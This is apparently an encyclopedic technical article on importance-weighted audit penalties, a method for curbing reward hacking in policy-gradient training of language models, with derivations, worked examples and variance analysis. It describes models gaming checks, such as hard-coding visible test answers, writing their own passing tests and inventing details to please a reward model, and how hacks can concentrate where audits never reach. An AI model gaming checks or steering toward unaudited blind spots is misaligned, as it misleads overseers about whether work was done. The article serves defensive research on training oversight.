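# Importance-weighted audit penalties in policy-gradient training

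## Training on a cheap score with occasional audits

An importance-weighted audit penalty is a correction to the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, a procedure scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Because every output needs a score, developers of language models use a cheap one, such as an automatic test, a quick human rating, or the output of a reward model, which is a second network trained to predict what people prefer. Models can learn to score well without doing the task. A more careful check would expose this, but it is too expensive to run on every output. Developers can instead check a small random share of outputs and, for each cheat they find, subtract from the reward a penalty divided by the probability of being checked. On average, the model then gets the same training signal as if every output had been checked.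 But the penalties are rare and very large, and training software contains several steps that shrink large numbers.

The *cheap reward* is the score that every output receives. An *audit* is the expensive check, assumed reliable unless stated otherwise. The *audit probability*, p, is the chance that a given output is audited, and the trainer knows it. A *hack* is an output that passes the cheap reward but would fail an audit. The *fine* is the amount the trainer subtracts from a hack's reward when an audit finds it. A *full audit* is the benchmark case in which p = 1.

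### Code that passes the wrong tests

Suppose a model has to write a function that sorts lists, and the reward comes from a quick check that runs the function on three lists the model can see. A program that only stores the sorted versions of those three lists will pass, though a full test suite with hundreds of other lists would reject it. As long as the reward depends only on the three visible lists, the stored answers earn as much as a real sorting routine, so training reinforces whichever one the model produces.

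Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a cruder version of this in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*. In one of their environments, built on LeetCode programming problems, the weak check runs either the problem's own tests or a test function that the response supplies, so a model can pass by writing its own test. The problem's real test suite serves as the audit. They started from a model that hacked in 24.2% of its training outputs. Without audits, that share averaged 53.4% over the last ten of forty further training steps.

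Reward models have the same weakness. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models against a reward model that happened to favor confident, specific answers. When the models were asked about studies, laws and companies that do not exist, the rate at which they invented details rose from 83% before training to 97% after it for one model, and from 95% to 100% for the other.

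Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a trainer cannot, in general, replace audits by looking for hacks in the record of rewards from the automatic check. They compare a case in which every response the check accepts is correct with one in which some accepted responses are hacks. The check gives the same rewards in both cases, so the prompts, outputs, rewards and gradients follow the same distribution, and any alarm computed from them goes off equally often in both. A person who reads the code and notices the stored answers is auditing, because they are adding information about correctness.

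*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described the underlying problem in 2016, a decade before this line of work. Its example was a cleaning robot whose true objective was slow to evaluate, roughly how happy a user would be with the office after looking at it in detail for a few hours. Training would have to rely on substitutes such as visible dirt. The paper proposed *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, crediting an earlier informal essay by one of its authors. In this setting, the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes but is judged on all of them. One suggested first experiment was to reveal the reward on a random 10% of episodes in simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole, and see whether the agent still learns nearly as fast. The agent can always ignore the other 90%, but learning is then generally very slow.

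When only some outputs are audited, the rest still carry a reward that models can game. Discarding the unaudited outputs wastes most of the data, but training on them counts every uncaught hack as a success.

### The policy-gradient update

A test suite returns a number, with no indication of how the number would change if the model's parameters changed. Policy-gradient methods get around this by differentiating the probability of the output instead of the score. The *policy* is the model regarded as a probability distribution, π(y | x), over outputs y given a prompt x. One round of training goes like this:

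1. The model samples outputs for a batch of prompts.
2. The trainer gives each output a reward r, which is the cheap reward minus any fine.
3. The algorithm subtracts a baseline b, an estimate of what the model would typically earn on that prompt. The difference, A = r − b, is the *advantage*.
4. It multiplies A by the *score vector*, ∇ log π(y | x), the gradient of the output's log-probability with respect to the parameters.
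5. It averages these products over the batch and moves the parameters a small step in the resulting direction.

Training makes an output more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. In the plain version of the method, the size of the update also scales with the size of the advantage, so a hack with a penalty of 200 changes the parameters about ten times as much as a hack with a penalty of 20.

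That plain version is REINFORCE. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, defined its update as the product of the learning rate, the reward minus a baseline, and the gradient of the log-probability of the sampled output. Williams also proved that if the baseline does not depend on the sampled output and all parameters share one constant learning rate, the average update equals that rate times the gradient of expected reward.

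*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization, or PPO. PPO reuses each batch for several passes of gradient steps. It clips the *probability ratio*, an action's current probability divided by its probability at sampling time, so that the objective stops improving once the policy drifts past a limit. Its baseline is normally a learned value function, a network trained to predict future reward.

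*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO drops the value function, which is typically a network about as large as the policy, and instead samples a group of outputs for each prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. Because an output's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with its group, practitioners often draw many more samples per prompt than with PPO, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. *DeepSeekMath* used 64.

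### When a hack stops paying

Let g be what a hack gains over an honest attempt, p the probability that a hack is audited, and F the fine. A hack then gains g − pF on average, so it does worse than an honest attempt when the *expected fine*, pF, exceeds g. With a gain of 1 and a fixed fine of 2, this requires auditing more than half of all hacks. At p = 0.1, the expected fine is 0.2, and a hack still gains 0.8 on average.

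The same condition appears in the update itself. Take a policy with a single parameter, the log-odds of hacking, that hacks with probability q and otherwise makes an honest attempt worth 0. Its score vector is just a number: 1 − q after a hack and −q after an honest attempt. Multiplying by the rewards and averaging gives an expected update of

q(1 − q)(g − pF).

With q = 1/4 and g = 1, this is about +0.19 without audits and −0.19 with an expected fine of 2. At an expected fine of 1 it is zero, so on average training neither encourages nor discourages the hack. Training pushes the policy away from hacking only if the expected fine is larger than the gain.

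The idea comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, treated offending as an ordinary choice: a person offends if the expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gave the example of a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine, which is an expected punishment of $100. Risk-neutral offenders respond only to this product of probability and fine. Because catching people is expensive and raising a fine is not, Becker concluded that the state would do best with such offenders by pushing the probability toward zero and raising the fine. For offenders who like risk, a higher probability deters more than a proportionally higher fine, and Becker thought the American crime data of the time suggested this pattern.

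In Becker's model, offenders know the odds of being caught and the penalty, at least roughly, so a fine can deter them even if nobody has ever paid it. A policy in training need not know the odds or the penalty. It is changed by gradient steps, and an audit that did not happen contributes nothing to a step. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies Becker's framework to language models and calls a behavior "incentivized" only when the training signal locally raises its probability, without suggesting that the model reasons about rewards. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* makes the broader claim that reward in deep reinforcement learning shapes an agent's cognition and does not become the thing the agent primarily values. The argument about penalties does not require this broader claim, because even if a model had worked out the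 audit rule and behaved accordingly, penalties would affect its updates only when they were actually imposed.

Wang and colleagues found that frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones with the same expected fine. In Becker's model, that pattern would indicate a taste for risk. But REINFORCE is risk neutral in Becker's sense, because its average update follows expected reward, so we would expect both to work equally well. A more mundane possibility is that something between the reward and the parameters shrinks large fines, so rare severe audits apply less than their nominal penalty.

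### A running example

In this example of how a penalty affects training, a hack scores 1 where an honest failure scores 0, so it gains 1 point. A full audit would take 2 points from every hack, leaving it at −1. Each batch has 256 outputs, in 32 groups of 8. A quarter of all outputs are hacks, so there are on average 64 hacks in a batch and two in a group. The remaining outputs are a mix of correct solutions, which also score 1, and honest failures.

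These numbers are close to a real setup. Li and colleagues used Countdown-Code, an arithmetic environment in which a model can cheat by rewriting the target number. They trained on 32 prompts with 8 responses each, starting from a model that hacked in 25.4% of outputs. Passing the weak test earned 1.2 and a well-formed failure earned 0.2, so the gain from passing was 1. The penalized reward was −0.8, 2 points below a pass. In both of their environments, they could have run the strong check on every response, but they chose to limit audits for the experiment.

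*Inverse-probability weighting*, or IPW, divides the 2-point fine by the audit probability:

| Audit probability | Fine | Reward of a caught hack | Expected fine | Average hacks caught per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 64 |
| 0.1 | 20 | −19 | 2 | 6.4 |
| 0.01 | 200 | −199 | 2 | 0.64 |

The expected fine is the same at every audit rate, and weighting also preserves the expected policy gradient under conditions derived in the next section. But at lower audit rates, the penalty falls on fewer batches. At p = 0.01, slightly more than half of all batches with 64 hacks contain no caught hack, and in those batches training reinforces hacking just as it would without audits.

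If one of 100 hacks is caught at this audit rate, the other 99 each receive a reward of +1 and the caught one receives −199. The total is −100, the same as under a full audit. But if some step in the software raises any reward below −10 to −10, the total becomes +89, and the policy is trained to hack. Nominal fines of 200 and 2,000 would give the same result under that limit. This is *saturation*, where increasing the fine past some point no longer increases the training signal.

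### The path of a fine

A fine can pass through six stages before it changes a parameter, though not every algorithm uses all of them:

1. Reward. The trainer subtracts the fine from the hack's cheap reward. Some implementations then clip rewards that fall outside a fixed range.
2. Value function. In PPO, a network learns to predict rewards by minimizing squared error, so a large fine produces a very large error. The network's predictions reflect that fine only from later batches on.
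3. Advantage. The algorithm subtracts the baseline, which is the value function's prediction in PPO and the group average in GRPO. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and one enormous fine inflates that standard deviation.
4. Ratio clip. Once repeated steps on the same batch have moved an action's probability far enough in the direction its advantage favors, PPO and GRPO stop pushing it further.
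5. Gradient clip. If the gradient for the whole batch is longer than a set limit, the trainer scales it down to that limit, shrinking the contributions of all the other outputs along with that of the fined hack.
6. Optimizer. This is commonly Adam, which scales each parameter's step by a running estimate of how large its recent gradients have been.

Even if weighted audits and a full audit impose the same expected penalty, they are guaranteed to be equivalent only at the first stage, before any clipping. Li and colleagues note that dividing by the group's standard deviation already makes their expected gradients differ. Even when the expected gradients match, the parameter updates may differ, because gradient clipping and adaptive optimizers do not scale updates in proportion to the gradient.

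## Why dividing by the audit probability keeps the expected gradient correct

Take one output y that the policy has already sampled. Its cheap reward and its score vector s are now fixed, and the only open question is whether the trainer audits it. Let m be 1 if the trainer does and 0 otherwise. Since m equals 1 with probability p,

E[m/p] = p · (1/p) + (1 − p) · 0 = 1.

Let a be the reward for passing the cheap check and c the reward that a hack would get under a full audit, so that a full audit imposes a fine of a − c. Under weighted audits, the reward of a hack is

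r = a − (m/p)(a − c).

The audit draw does not affect a, c or s. Averaging over m therefore gives

E[r s] = (a − E[m/p](a − c)) s = (a − (a − c)) s = c s,

which is what the same hack contributes to the update under a full audit. An output that is not a hack keeps its reward whether or not the trainer audits it, so its contribution also matches. Because the two sides agree for every single output, they agree on average over all the outputs the policy might sample. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the sampled output changes neither side, because score vectors average to zero under the policy that produced the outputs.

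In the running example with p = 0.1, the average reward of a hack is 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · (−19) = −1, the same as under a full audit.

The result also holds for agents that take many actions before anyone checks the outcome. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers a setting in which each training episode is verified with a fixed probability. With the weighted return, REINFORCE gives an unbiased estimate of the true objective's gradient, and the predicted outcome affects only the noise in that estimate. Training on the prediction alone leaves a bias that the policy can learn to exploit.

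### A method from survey sampling

Suppose a statistics office wants the total sales of all firms in a country. It visits every large firm but only one small firm in fifty. Adding up the sales of the visited firms would badly undercount the small ones, so the office multiplies the sales of each small firm it visits by fifty.

Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, derived the general estimator, which weights each sampled unit by one over its probability of entering the sample. Montaquila and Kalton, in *Sampling from Finite Populations*, derive this weight from the condition for an unbiased estimate. Units outside the sample get weight 0, and the estimated total is unbiased if each unit's weight averages 1 across possible samples. A unit that enters with probability π must therefore have weight 1/π when it is sampled.

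De Waal and Scholtus (2023) explain in *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years* that the formula mattered because it showed that sampling units with different probabilities can still give unbiased estimates, as long as those probabilities are known and none is zero. In training, the outputs in a batch correspond to the firms, and the quantity to total is each output's correction multiplied by its score vector.

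### What a caught hack receives in GRPO

Li and colleagues write the reward of a caught hack as

a + (c − a)/p.

In Countdown-Code, a pass earned a = 1.2, the target for a hack was c = −0.8, and audits covered a share p = 0.28 of the outputs that passed the weak test. A caught hack therefore received a + (c − a)/p = 1.2 + (−2)/0.28 ≈ −5.94. Uncaught hacks kept their 1.2, so the average reward for a hack was 0.28 · (−5.94) + 0.72 · 1.2 ≈ −0.8.

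The formula divides only the correction by p. Dividing the whole audited reward by p would give a caught hack −0.8/0.28 = −2.86. The average reward of a hack would then be about +0.06, because unaudited hacks would still earn 1.2 and the formula would have no term to offset it.

*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same construction to choose among customer-service systems. A language model scores every case, and human experts review some of them. A system's estimated quality is its average model score plus the weighted average of the human score minus the model score. This difference can be positive or negative, so the method also corrects a language model that scores good work too low. A penalty for hacks is the special case in which the check applied to every output errs only by accepting bad ones.

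### Auditing whole groups or single outputs

Because GRPO's baseline is the group average, a fine on one output also changes the advantages of the others. Li and colleagues show that this does no harm to the expectation as long as the trainer only subtracts the group mean. They hold a batch fixed and let the audits be the only random element. If hack i has audit probability πᵢ and would receive cᵢ when caught, its expected reward is

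E[rᵢ] = a + πᵢ(cᵢ − a).

Each advantage is a reward minus an average of rewards, and the gradient is a sum of advantages times fixed score vectors. The gradient is therefore linear in the rewards, so its expectation depends only on the expected rewards. The audit scheme affects these only through πᵢ(cᵢ − a), the audit probability of each hack times its correction (Lemma 1 of the paper). A full audit applies the correction c − a with probability 1, and a weighted audit applies (c − a)/p with probability p, so the expected correction is c − a in both cases.

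The lemma also covers audits without weighting. If Li and colleagues gave caught hacks an unweighted reward of −0.8 at p = 0.28, auditing would lower a hack's expected reward by 0.56, whereas a full audit would lower it by 2. The expected reward of a hack would be 0.64, still well above the 0.2 for a well-formed failure.

Nothing in the proof requires the audit decisions to be independent of each other. A trainer can audit outputs one at a time or pick whole groups and audit everything in them, and the expected gradient is the same if each hack has the same chance of an audit. To see this in numbers, take a group of eight with two hacks, two correct solutions and four honest failures, with p = 0.1 and a fine of 20:

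| Audit result | Chance, single outputs | Chance, whole group | Advantage of a hack | Advantage of a correct solution | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hack caught | 0.81 | 0.90 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| One hack caught | 0.18 | 0 | −17 (caught), +3 (other) | +3 | +2 |
| Both hacks caught | 0.01 | 0.10 | −14.5 | +5.5 | +4.5 |
| Average under either scheme | | | −1 | +1 | 0 |

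A full audit gives exactly the advantages in the last row. The advantages from any single audited batch differ greatly from these values, and their spread around them differs between the two schemes. Similarly, in Montaquila and Kalton's formulas for survey sampling, the probability that two units are sampled together appears in the variance of the estimate but not in the estimate itself.

The group mean does not quite meet the requirements for a baseline in Williams's theorem, because it includes each output's own reward. When the outputs in a group of K are independent samples, this multiplies the expected gradient by 1 − 1/K, which is 7/8 here. The factor is the same for weighted audits and a full audit, so their expected gradients still agree. However, dividing by the group's standard deviation is not linear in the rewards, so the lemma no longer holds.

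### Estimating the gradient of the hack probability

Audits can also correct the gradient directly, without changing any reward. Moya and colleagues use the same weights to estimate how the probability of a hack changes with the parameters. Their estimator rests on the identity

∇ P(hack) = E[1(hack) · s],

where 1(hack) is 1 for a hack and 0 for anything else. The trainer audits each accepted output with a known positive probability. If the audit finds a hack, the trainer records the output's score vector divided by its audit probability; every other output, audited or not, counts as zero. The estimate is the average of these records over all the outputs the policy generated.

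With the one-parameter policy from the previous section, which hacks a quarter of the time, the true gradient is ¼ · ¾ = 0.1875. A batch of 256 outputs contains 64 hacks on average, of which a 10% audit catches 6.4. Each caught hack has a score of 0.75, so it contributes 0.75/0.1 = 7.5 after dividing by the audit probability. The expected total is 6.4 · 7.5 = 48, and dividing by the batch size gives 48/256 = 0.1875, which matches the true gradient.

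Moya and colleagues remove the part of this estimate that points along the gradient of the proxy reward, then subtract a multiple of the remainder from the update. Removing that part means that, to first order, the correction does not slow the rise in accepted outputs. Without this step, subtracting λ times the estimate would have the same expected effect as a weighted penalty of λ. Unlike the penalty, the correction never enters the reward, so reward clipping and advantage normalization cannot shrink it. The guarantee holds only on average, so the correction from a single batch can fail to reduce hacking.

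### Conditions, and what happens without them

The derivation needs m/p to average 1 for every hack, which fails if some hacks have no chance of an audit. Suppose the audit software cannot handle programs that run for more than ten minutes, so the trainer never audits them. If 16 of the 64 hacks in a batch are this slow, m is always 0 for those 16. They keep their reward of 1 however heavily the trainer penalizes the other 48, and training favors slow hacks over fast ones. Moya and colleagues exclude accepted outputs with zero audit probability from their guarantee. Ao and colleagues require a minimum probability, which a trainer could implement as a small base rate of audits for all outputs. Outputs that the initial check rejects can be exempt because they cannot be hacks.

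The trainer must also know the audit probability p. Suppose the trainer intends to audit 10% of outputs and sets the fine at 20, but half the audits crash and return nothing. The real probability is then 0.05 and the expected fine is 1, which only cancels the gain from hacking. Survey statisticians face the same problem when people don't respond. Montaquila and Kalton describe the usual remedy, which is to raise the weights of similar people who did. A trainer could likewise count the completed audits and divide the penalty by 0.05 instead of 0.1. But this works only if crashes are unrelated to hacking among otherwise similar outputs. If hacks crash the audit more often than honest programs, the correction will be too small.

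Often a trainer will want to audit suspicious outputs more than others. This is fine as long as the weights use the probability that applied to each output. Suppose a detector flags 10% of outputs, and the trainer audits 82% of those and 2% of the rest. The overall rate is 10%, and it is tempting to use that number for everything:

| Outputs | Audit probability | Expected fine, dividing by the overall 0.1 | Fine, dividing by each output's own p | Expected fine, dividing by each output's own p |
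|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.82 | 16.4 | 2.44 | 2 |
| Not flagged | 0.02 | 0.4 | 100 | 2 |

If the fine is divided by the overall audit rate, a hack that the detector misses still gains 0.6 on average, while a flagged one loses 15.4. This trains the policy to hack in ways that the detector misses. If the fine is instead divided by each output's own audit probability, both kinds of hack face an expected fine of 2.

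An audit rule can give some outputs zero audit probability even without a detector. For example, a trainer might audit every output whose text hashes to a number ending in zero. This selects about one output in ten, but any particular text is either always audited or never audited. If a hack goes unaudited once, it will go unaudited every time the policy writes the same text, so its true audit probability is 0, not 0.1.

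A human reviewer who skims the outputs and picks the ones that look wrong creates a similar problem, because the recorded p does not reflect what the reviewer saw. Ao and colleagues allow the audit decision to depend on the history, the case and its cheap score, but not on the outcome that only the audit reveals. They also prove that recording unequal probabilities does not correct the estimate unless the calculation uses them. When the cheap score influences which cases are reviewed, a plain average of the reviewed cases can converge to the wrong value.

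Finally, weighting reproduces, on average, a full audit by the same auditor, including that auditor's mistakes. If the test suite has no empty-list case, a program that fails only on empty lists passes every audit and keeps its full reward at any p. Li and colleagues warn that a strong verifier with blind spots would push the policy toward those blind spots. Likewise, if the suite wrongly rejects correct recursive solutions, each receives an expected penalty of 2, and the policy learns to avoid recursion. Random misses are less serious. If audits miss a random 20% of hacks, the expected penalty falls from 2 to 1.6, which still exceeds the gain from hacking, and a trainer who knows the miss rate can correct for it by also dividing by 0.8.

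### When the division makes a difference

If every output has the same audit probability p, dividing by p only sets the size of the fine. Dividing a fine of 2 by 0.1 gives the same algorithm as setting the fine to 20, and the weighted reward of −5.94 in Countdown-Code amounts to a fixed fine of 7.14. The formula is still useful if the audit rate changes during training. When the rate drops from 10% to 5%, the expected value of a fixed fine of 20 falls from 2 to 1, while the formula raises the fine to 40 and keeps the expected value at 2.

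Once p varies between outputs, no single fine can keep the expected gradient correct, as the detector example shows. There are still good reasons to let p vary. Ao and colleagues prove that, for estimating average quality on a fixed audit budget, the best audit probability is proportional to the square root of the expected squared gap between the human and cheap scores. If 64% of flagged outputs and 4% of the others were hacks, each with the same gap, flagged outputs would be four times as likely to be audited under this rule, a much smaller difference than the 41-fold one in the table. The best audit probability for estimating a gradient would also depend on the length of each score vector, but the weights would work in the same way.

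### From the gradient to the parameters

These results concern the gradient at one fixed policy. With plain gradient steps, the first parameter update is also unbiased, because it is the gradient times a constant. By the second step, the policy depends on which hacks the first audits caught, and the gradient is not a linear function of the parameters. The average of many weighted runs can therefore differ from a run with full audits, though smaller steps reduce the difference.

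A nonlinear stage, such as gradient clipping, can break the equivalence within a single step. Suppose positive gradients favor the hack, and the gradient for one parameter is +1 in nine batches out of ten and −19 in the tenth. The average is −1, so training should discourage hacking. If the trainer clips gradients to a maximum length of 1, the −19 becomes −1 and the average becomes 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8. The average step then favors the hack, even though the gradient was unbiased before clipping.

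Some nonlinear stages do less damage. *ViRA* (2026), a paper on training agents that work with very large images, analyzes dividing an unbiased gradient by a scale computed from the same sample. The result is not exactly unbiased at any finite sample size, but as the sample grows, it converges to a positive multiple of the true gradient, which has the right direction. This limit is harder to rely on when fines are large and rare, because many batches contain no caught hack.

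A full audit does not remove these distortions either. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* points out that PPO's clipping, repeated passes over a batch and learned value function all bias the update even when every reward is exact. PPO therefore departs from the true gradient with either weighted or full audits, and it may do so in different ways because the rewards are distributed so differently.

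## How much noise the weighting adds

Weighted audits match a full audit only on average, and each update uses a single random draw of audits. To see how far one draw can stray, write h for the hack rate, the chance that an output is a hack, and D for the fine under a full audit, which is 2 in the running example. Treat the outputs as independent. An output then receives a penalty of D/p with probability hp, when it is a hack and the trainer audits it, and no penalty otherwise. Its average penalty is

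hp · D/p = hD,

whatever the audit probability. The average squared penalty is hp · (D/p)² = D²h/p, and subtracting the square of the average gives the variance:

D²h/p − (hD)² = D²h(1/p − h).

Under a full audit, the variance is D²h(1 − h), which comes from chance variation in how many outputs are hacks. Randomly choosing which outputs to audit adds D²h(1/p − 1).

With h = 0.25, D = 2 and batches of 256, the average penalty is 0.5 per output at every audit rate, but the noise around it differs:

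| Audit probability | Variance of one output's penalty | Part due to the audit draw | Standard deviation of the batch average | Average hacks caught per batch | Batches with no caught hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.05 | 64 | almost none |
| 0.1 | 9.75 | 9 | 0.20 | 6.4 | 0.15% |
| 0.01 | 99.75 | 99 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 53% |

The last column is (1 − hp)²⁵⁶. At p = 0.01, the standard deviation of the batch average is larger than the average itself.

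Auditing whole groups increases this noise. If each of the 32 groups contains two hacks and the trainer audits 1% of groups, the trainer catches hacks in pairs. This doubles the variance that the audit draw adds to the batch average, and about 72% of batches contain no catch.

### From the penalty to the gradient

A penalty changes the parameters only through its product with the score vector s, so the noise in the update also depends on how long the hacks' score vectors are. With the identity E[1(hack) · s] = ∇P(hack) from the previous section, the variance of this product, summed over all parameters, is

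D² ( E[1(hack) ‖s‖²] / p − ‖∇P(hack)‖² ).

Compared with a full audit, the weighting adds noise equal to D²(1/p − 1) · E[1(hack) ‖s‖²]. This amount is the same for any baseline that does not depend on the audits.

Two hacks with the same penalty can add very different amounts of noise. A text's score vector is the sum of its tokens' score vectors, and its expected squared norm grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. A 2,000-token hack would therefore add about ten times as much gradient variance as a 200-token one, unless the trainer divides by the number of tokens. A hack that the policy writes with near certainty has a score vector close to zero, so catching it changes the gradient very little.

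Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same dependence in *Stable Asynchrony*, where they trained language models on outputs from an outdated copy of the policy. Their weight w is each output's probability ratio rather than an audit weight. In the baseline that minimizes the variance of their gradient, each output counts in proportion to w²‖s‖², so outputs with a large weight w and a long score vector s count most.

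For the one-parameter policy from the first section, with a hack rate of 25% and no baseline, the average update is −0.19. Across batches of 256, its standard deviation is 0.02 under a full audit, 0.14 at p = 0.1 and 0.47 at p = 0.01. Relative to a full audit, the variance of the gradient is 49 times higher at p = 0.1 and 529 times higher at p = 0.01, while the variance of the penalty alone is only 13 and 133 times higher. The gradient's variance rises more because the point for passing and the fine offset each other within every hack under a full audit, whereas with rare audits most hacks get only the point and a few get a very large fine.

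Even these figures are probably optimistic for a language model. All hacks by the one-parameter policy have the same score, so a fine on one discourages all equally. In a language model, the score vector of a caught hack also reflects features specific to that text, such as its variable names and phrasing, and a fine of 200 discourages those features too.

### Most batches push toward hacking

Variance leaves out the direction of the errors. Suppose exactly 64 of the 256 outputs in a batch are hacks and p = 0.01. With a learning rate of 1, the one-parameter policy then receives these updates to its log-odds of hacking:

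| Hacks caught | Share of batches (rounded) | Update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | +0.19 |
| 1 | 34% | −0.40 |
| 2 | 11% | −0.98 |
| 3 or more | 3% | −1.57 or lower |

The average is −0.19, as it should be. But the batches without a catch push the policy toward hacking, and the rarer batches with a catch have to more than reverse that push.

With symmetric noise of the same mean and standard deviation, only about 34% of batches would push toward hacking. *Skewness* measures how lopsided the noise is, and is zero for symmetric noise. For the penalty on a single output, it is 1.2 under a full audit, 6.1 at p = 0.1 and 19.9 at p = 0.01. When audits are rare, the skewness of a batch average is roughly one over the square root of the expected number of catches, or about 1.25 at p = 0.01. At p = 0.1 it is only about 0.4, and a batch with 64 hacks pushes toward hacking if the trainer catches three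 or fewer. This happens about 11% of the time, close to the 9% that symmetric noise would give.

Skewness matters when part of the training algorithm shrinks large values, as gradient clipping did in the previous section's example. If the algorithm only added and averaged, skewness would matter little over a long run.

### How long the noise takes to average out

Averaging over N batches divides the variance by N. When audits are rare, the standard deviation of the average penalty, as a share of its mean, is about one over the square root of the number of hacks caught. Estimating the penalty to within 10% therefore takes about 100 catches. At a hack rate of 25%, this requires about 15 batches at p = 0.1 and 156 at p = 0.01. Fewer batches are needed to get only the direction right. With 25 batches at p = 0.01, the standard deviation of the one-parameter policy's average update is half its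 mean.

Weighting saves audits only by adding noise, because it does not make each audit more informative. At p = 0.01, the trainer needs 133 batches to reduce the variance of the penalty to that of one fully audited batch. Those batches contain about 340 audits, compared with 256 in the fully audited batch. The extra noise can still be acceptable, because a full audit may be more precise than training requires. In the one-parameter example, the average update under a full audit is nine times its standard deviation.

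As training makes hacks rarer, the noise falls in absolute terms. At p = 0.01, the variance of the penalty drops from 99.75 at a hack rate of 25% to about 4 at a hack rate of 1%. But the average penalty falls faster than the standard deviation, so the signal becomes harder to detect. At a hack rate of 1%, a batch contains 2.56 hacks on average, and the trainer catches one about every 39 batches. Catching 100 would take about 3,900 batches.

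If training fails instead, the noise grows. At any audit probability p below one half, the variance of the penalty rises until the hack rate reaches 100%, where it is 396 for p = 0.01. Under a full audit, the variance peaks at a hack rate of 50% and falls to zero when every output is a hack, because every output then gets the same fine.

### Older results on rare feedback

Theorists have studied how much a learner loses by seeing few labels. In *label-efficient prediction*, a forecaster makes n predictions with the help of a fixed set of experts but sees only the outcomes it asks for, at most m of them. Its *regret* is its total loss minus that of the best expert. The textbook *Prediction Learning and Games* proves that, with two experts, for any forecaster there is a sequence of outcomes that makes its expected regret at least 0.14 · n/√m. With 100 labels, that is 0.014 per prediction, however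 many predictions it makes. *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2005) gives matching upper and lower bounds. So in the worst case, precision depends on the number of labels, just as the precision of the penalty depends on the number of catches.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also prove that the average regret can fall to zero even if the number of labels grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of predictions, though it may fall slowly. Easier problems may need fewer labels than the worst case suggests. In simulations of 50,000 predictions, *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) reports only slightly higher regret for a forecaster that chose when to request a label than for one that saw every label.

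Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, apply inverse-probability weighting to labels that a learner requests with a chosen probability. They prove that the estimated losses converge to the true ones if the probability never falls below a minimum, p_min, but their bound on the error grows in proportion to 1/p_min. By this bound, the learner may need up to 2/p_min² times as many labels as ordinary supervised learning, or 20,000 times as many when p_min is 0.01.

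This is much more pessimistic than the variance formula, under which the penalty is only 133 times noisier at that audit rate, because the proof uses the largest value a weighted loss can take and ignores how rarely it occurs. For a constant audit rate and a fair number of catches, the variance is the better guide. Beygelzimer and colleagues also avoid the dependence on p_min by making the probability of requesting a label at least as large as the difference that label could make between the remaining candidates, so a weighted difference can never exceed 1. By contrast, a fine of 2 divided by 0.01 combines a large correction with a small probability of applying it.

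In *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) had algorithms estimate the value of a fixed policy in small random environments where an event with probability 0.001 brought an average reward of 10,000. Like a weighted fine, this reward was inversely proportional to the event's probability, so its average contribution stayed at 10. They counted every 2,300 real steps of temporal-difference learning, a standard estimation method, as one step, which gave it a 90% chance of seeing the event in each counted step. Its errors were still larger than those of two methods that simulated the event more often and gave it less weight.

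In a second task, the algorithms estimated the value of a policy for building a telecommunications network in which links occasionally failed. Because rewards ranged from about −10 million to 100,000, Frank and colleagues started with a learning rate of 2⁻¹⁵, or about 0.00003. Their method simulated a failure of each link about every 54 days instead of every four years. Temporal-difference learning eventually reached the same estimate, but slowly and with high variance. Ciosek and Whiteson (2016) applied a similar idea to policy gradients. Their method learned which conditions to simulate to minimize the variance of the gradient, and it greatly outperformed existing methods when rare events mattered.

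Both remedies make a rare event common and reduce its weight. A 1% audit does the reverse, because hacks are common in the running example and the audit makes their punishment rare.

### Lowering the learning rate

A trainer can divide the learning rate by 100 instead of collecting 100 batches before each update, so that many audit draws contribute before the policy has moved far. With plain gradient steps, taking 100 times as many steps at a hundredth of the learning rate moves the policy about as far on average, with a hundredth of the noise variance.

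Mitra and Gopalan (2019), in *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning*, describe a similar limit for label-efficient prediction. The learner estimates losses by dividing each observed loss by the share of rounds with a label, and the standard analysis requires the learning rate times any estimated loss to be at most 1. The learning rate therefore cannot exceed that share, which is 0.01 when 1% of rounds have labels. Mitra and Gopalan's algorithm avoids this restriction, but its regret bound still has a factor of one over the share of labeled rounds.

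Huang and colleagues propose a milder reduction for Adam-type optimizers. They multiply the learning rate by the square root of the ratio of the *effective sample size* to the batch size. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is the number of equally weighted outputs that would give about the same noise. For caught hacks with equal weights, it is the number caught. If catching 1% of hacks counts as a ratio of 0.01, the learning rate would be a tenth of its usual value rather than a hundredth. They observed the problem this rule is meant to prevent when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on math problems with outputs ten updates old. The effective sample size collapsed first, and then reward and accuracy dropped sharply.

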